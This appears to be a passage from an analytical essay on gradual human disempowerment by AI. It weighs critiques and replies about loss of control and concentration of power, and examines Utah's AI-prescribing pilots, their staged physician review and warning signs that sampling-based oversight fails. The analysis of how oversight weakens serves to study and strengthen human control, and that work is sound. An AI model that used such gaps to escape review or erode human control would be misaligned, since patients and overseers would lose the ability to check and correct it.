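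Jedlička expects AI to produce similar conflict between people whose living depends on it and people it displaces. He also expects it to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China because their laws and institutions differ. This uneven spread would make a single worldwide loss of control less likely. His main proposal is that fear of advanced AI could transform society before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity", the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development. People's reactions to a forecast of disempowerment could then prevent it from coming true.

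The history of risk tools gives him considerable support. A trade union and privacy groups ended SyRI, former supporters abandoned pretrial scores, and many agencies withdrew tools under public pressure. These cases don't fit the picture of a society that gives up control without resistance. But the opponents often won slowly and relied on courts, journalists and staff who were willing to talk.

Jedlička in turn concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Societies have often corrected themselves, but he grants that this may be little guide to how they would cope with AI that is cleverer than people. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

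Kulveit and colleagues wrote before this critique appeared, but they considered whether people would notice the danger and unite against it, and answered "Not necessarily". Companies could use AI profits to weaken the opposition, and solving one problem can worsen another. For example, if a state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can live without wages, but they then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. AI-run policing might also predict protests and stop them before they win concessions.

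The reply shows how resistance could fail but doesn't establish that it would, and it relies heavily on forms of surveillance and policing that go far beyond those in these cases. Jedlička's critique is a good reason to doubt that human control would decline smoothly, but it doesn't show that opponents would act in time or win.

### Whether institutions serve people now

Another challenge from 2026, to the first of the six claims, is that schools, news media and governments may already serve a minority. If so, AI would speed up a decline that has begun without it, and plans that rely on healthy institutions to control AI would fail. Some evidence comes from a 2014 study of 1,779 United States policy questions from 1981 to 2002, in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that a majority of citizens generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organized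 interests.

Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this in a footnote. They use "alignment" to mean how far a system gives people what they want, and they do not claim that present systems do so completely or justly. On this reading, their argument requires only that people now have some influence that AI could take away. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, defends the premise similarly, noting that populations have grown, become richer and lived longer despite wars and pollution.

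This answer resolves the logical problem, but the claim is still hard to test because nobody has measured how much influence people have to lose. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest some measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

The starting point also affects how soon the danger would arrive. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a sequence in which institutions come to see human deliberation as a harmful delay and delegate more, people lose their skills, and eventually nobody can contest the machines' decisions. Critics of the premise think this decline in skill and judgment began before large-scale delegation to AI. In the history of risk tools, Robodebt supports the first step, but the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak, and in no case did people become unable to contest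 the decisions.

### Everyone, or everyone except a few

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, informal notes on the paper, accepts that most people might lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI did all the work, the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. Presidents and company heads would keep their formal powers and could ask AI advisers whether they were about to lose them. Assuming developers have learned to make AI pursue the goals they intend, the author guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI. The notes add that handing decisions to a competent and trustworthy AI could be good for people, and that slow problems leave time to respond.

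People who speak as the paper's authors wrote several replies in the comments. In one reply, the commenter argues that formal ownership is different from control. British officials have collected customs duties in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century, but the monarch no longer decides how to spend the money. An AI that serves a government might likewise serve the institution rather than the person in charge. In another reply, the commenter suggests that leaders could knowingly give up control in exchange for wealth and power during their lifetimes, and that rivals would feel pressure to do the same.

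A different commenter objects that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed. If that is the right comparison, the danger looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

Risk tools mostly moved power from some people to others. Robodebt took control from recipients and case officers, while senior officials could still pause the system, and did. Credit scoring strengthened insurers and the firms that sell credit data. These cases look more like a concentration of power than a loss of control by everyone, though the tools could not act on their own. Robodebt also lasted a long time, which weakens the idea that slowly developing problems are dealt with in time.

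80,000 Hours considers gradual disempowerment potentially very important but is "very uncertain" how likely its various forms are. It finds them hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI and from the question of whether AI systems could matter morally. It lists four reasons someone might give the problem less weight: advanced AI may help solve it; AI that is not plotting against people may be unlikely to cause a catastrophe; there may be no good solutions; and a future in which AI has most of the control might not be bad. The history of risk tools can do little to show whether any of these reasons is correct.

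### Utah's AI prescribers

Utah shows how a government can let today's AI make a decision that a professional normally makes. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can arrange for a company to test a product under relaxed rules for a limited period, but according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must agree. Banta (2026), in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*, reports that the state uses these tests to learn which permanent rules it needs.

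The first medical pilot, run by the company Doctronic, began in January 2026. It lets AI renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that it was the first program in the country to allow this without a clinician's decision. Another company, Legion, has a renewal pilot in which the AI must pass a patient to a human clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania.

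In October the state went further and approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and the service starts at $4.99 a month. The table combines Bruce's account with those in Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* and a summary of the Legion pilot by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

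| Pilot | What a physician checks before the prescription goes out | What a physician checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | The first 250 renewals in each class of drug | A random sample of about 10% |
| Legion | The first 250 requests | The next 1,000 requests, then a monthly random sample |
| Nolla | Every prescription for the first 100 patients | Decisions up to the 500th patient, then a weekly sample |

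Several features of Nolla's contract make the delegation easier to reverse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and covers only the services in the company's written proposal. All the parties must sign any change to that proposal. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm, and it may not imply that the state endorses the product.

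Doctors have had less influence over the program. On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They complained that nobody had consulted the board and warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment "for months or years" without a proper assessment. The state declined the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In May, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

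The program has since grown. Besides Nolla's, the state approved two more pilots in October, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The state also brought in outside evaluators, and the governor signed an order on using AI across state government, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements*.

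On November 24 the AI office published a draft law for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's assessment of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. By that standard, Nolla's physicians would provide meaningful review for only the first 100 patients. The draft would not ban systems that work without such review, but it would hold the company responsible as a healthcare provider and expose it to malpractice claims.

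### What would count as a warning in Utah

The plan is to loosen checks from one stage to the next, so the concern is whether the evidence justifies each change, not the change itself. Legion's AI must agree with physicians in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most nine. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first test. Physicians who see the AI's decision before making their own may also agree with it too readily.

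Small trials provide little evidence about rare harms. If none of *n* patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3 / *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit is 3% for Nolla's first 100 patients and 0.6% for 500.

Random sampling can also be slow to reveal a new fault. If a physician checks 10% of renewals, the chance that the sample includes none of *k* faulty ones is 0.9ᵏ. It would take 29 faulty renewals for the sample to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and the physician would still have to recognize it.

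Several developments in Utah would therefore be worrying:

1. The state lets a company move to lighter checks after it has missed its targets, or drops the targets.
2. A system starts to prescribe stronger drugs or treat new conditions without going back to full review. (Doctronic's pilot guards against part of this by restarting the count for each class of drug.)
3. Pharmacists, patients or emergency doctors find serious mistakes that the samples missed.
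4. Physicians approve deliberately wrong prescriptions that an evaluator has slipped in among the real ones.
5. The state renews an agreement without publishing how often physicians disagreed with the AI and what happened to the patients.

For now, a patient in Utah can still go to a doctor for acne cream or a refill, so the state could end these pilots without leaving people untreated. That would become harder if clinics expected the AI to handle renewals and cut the staff who do that work. Utah could watch for this by asking clinics each year how many renewals they could process if the pilots stopped.
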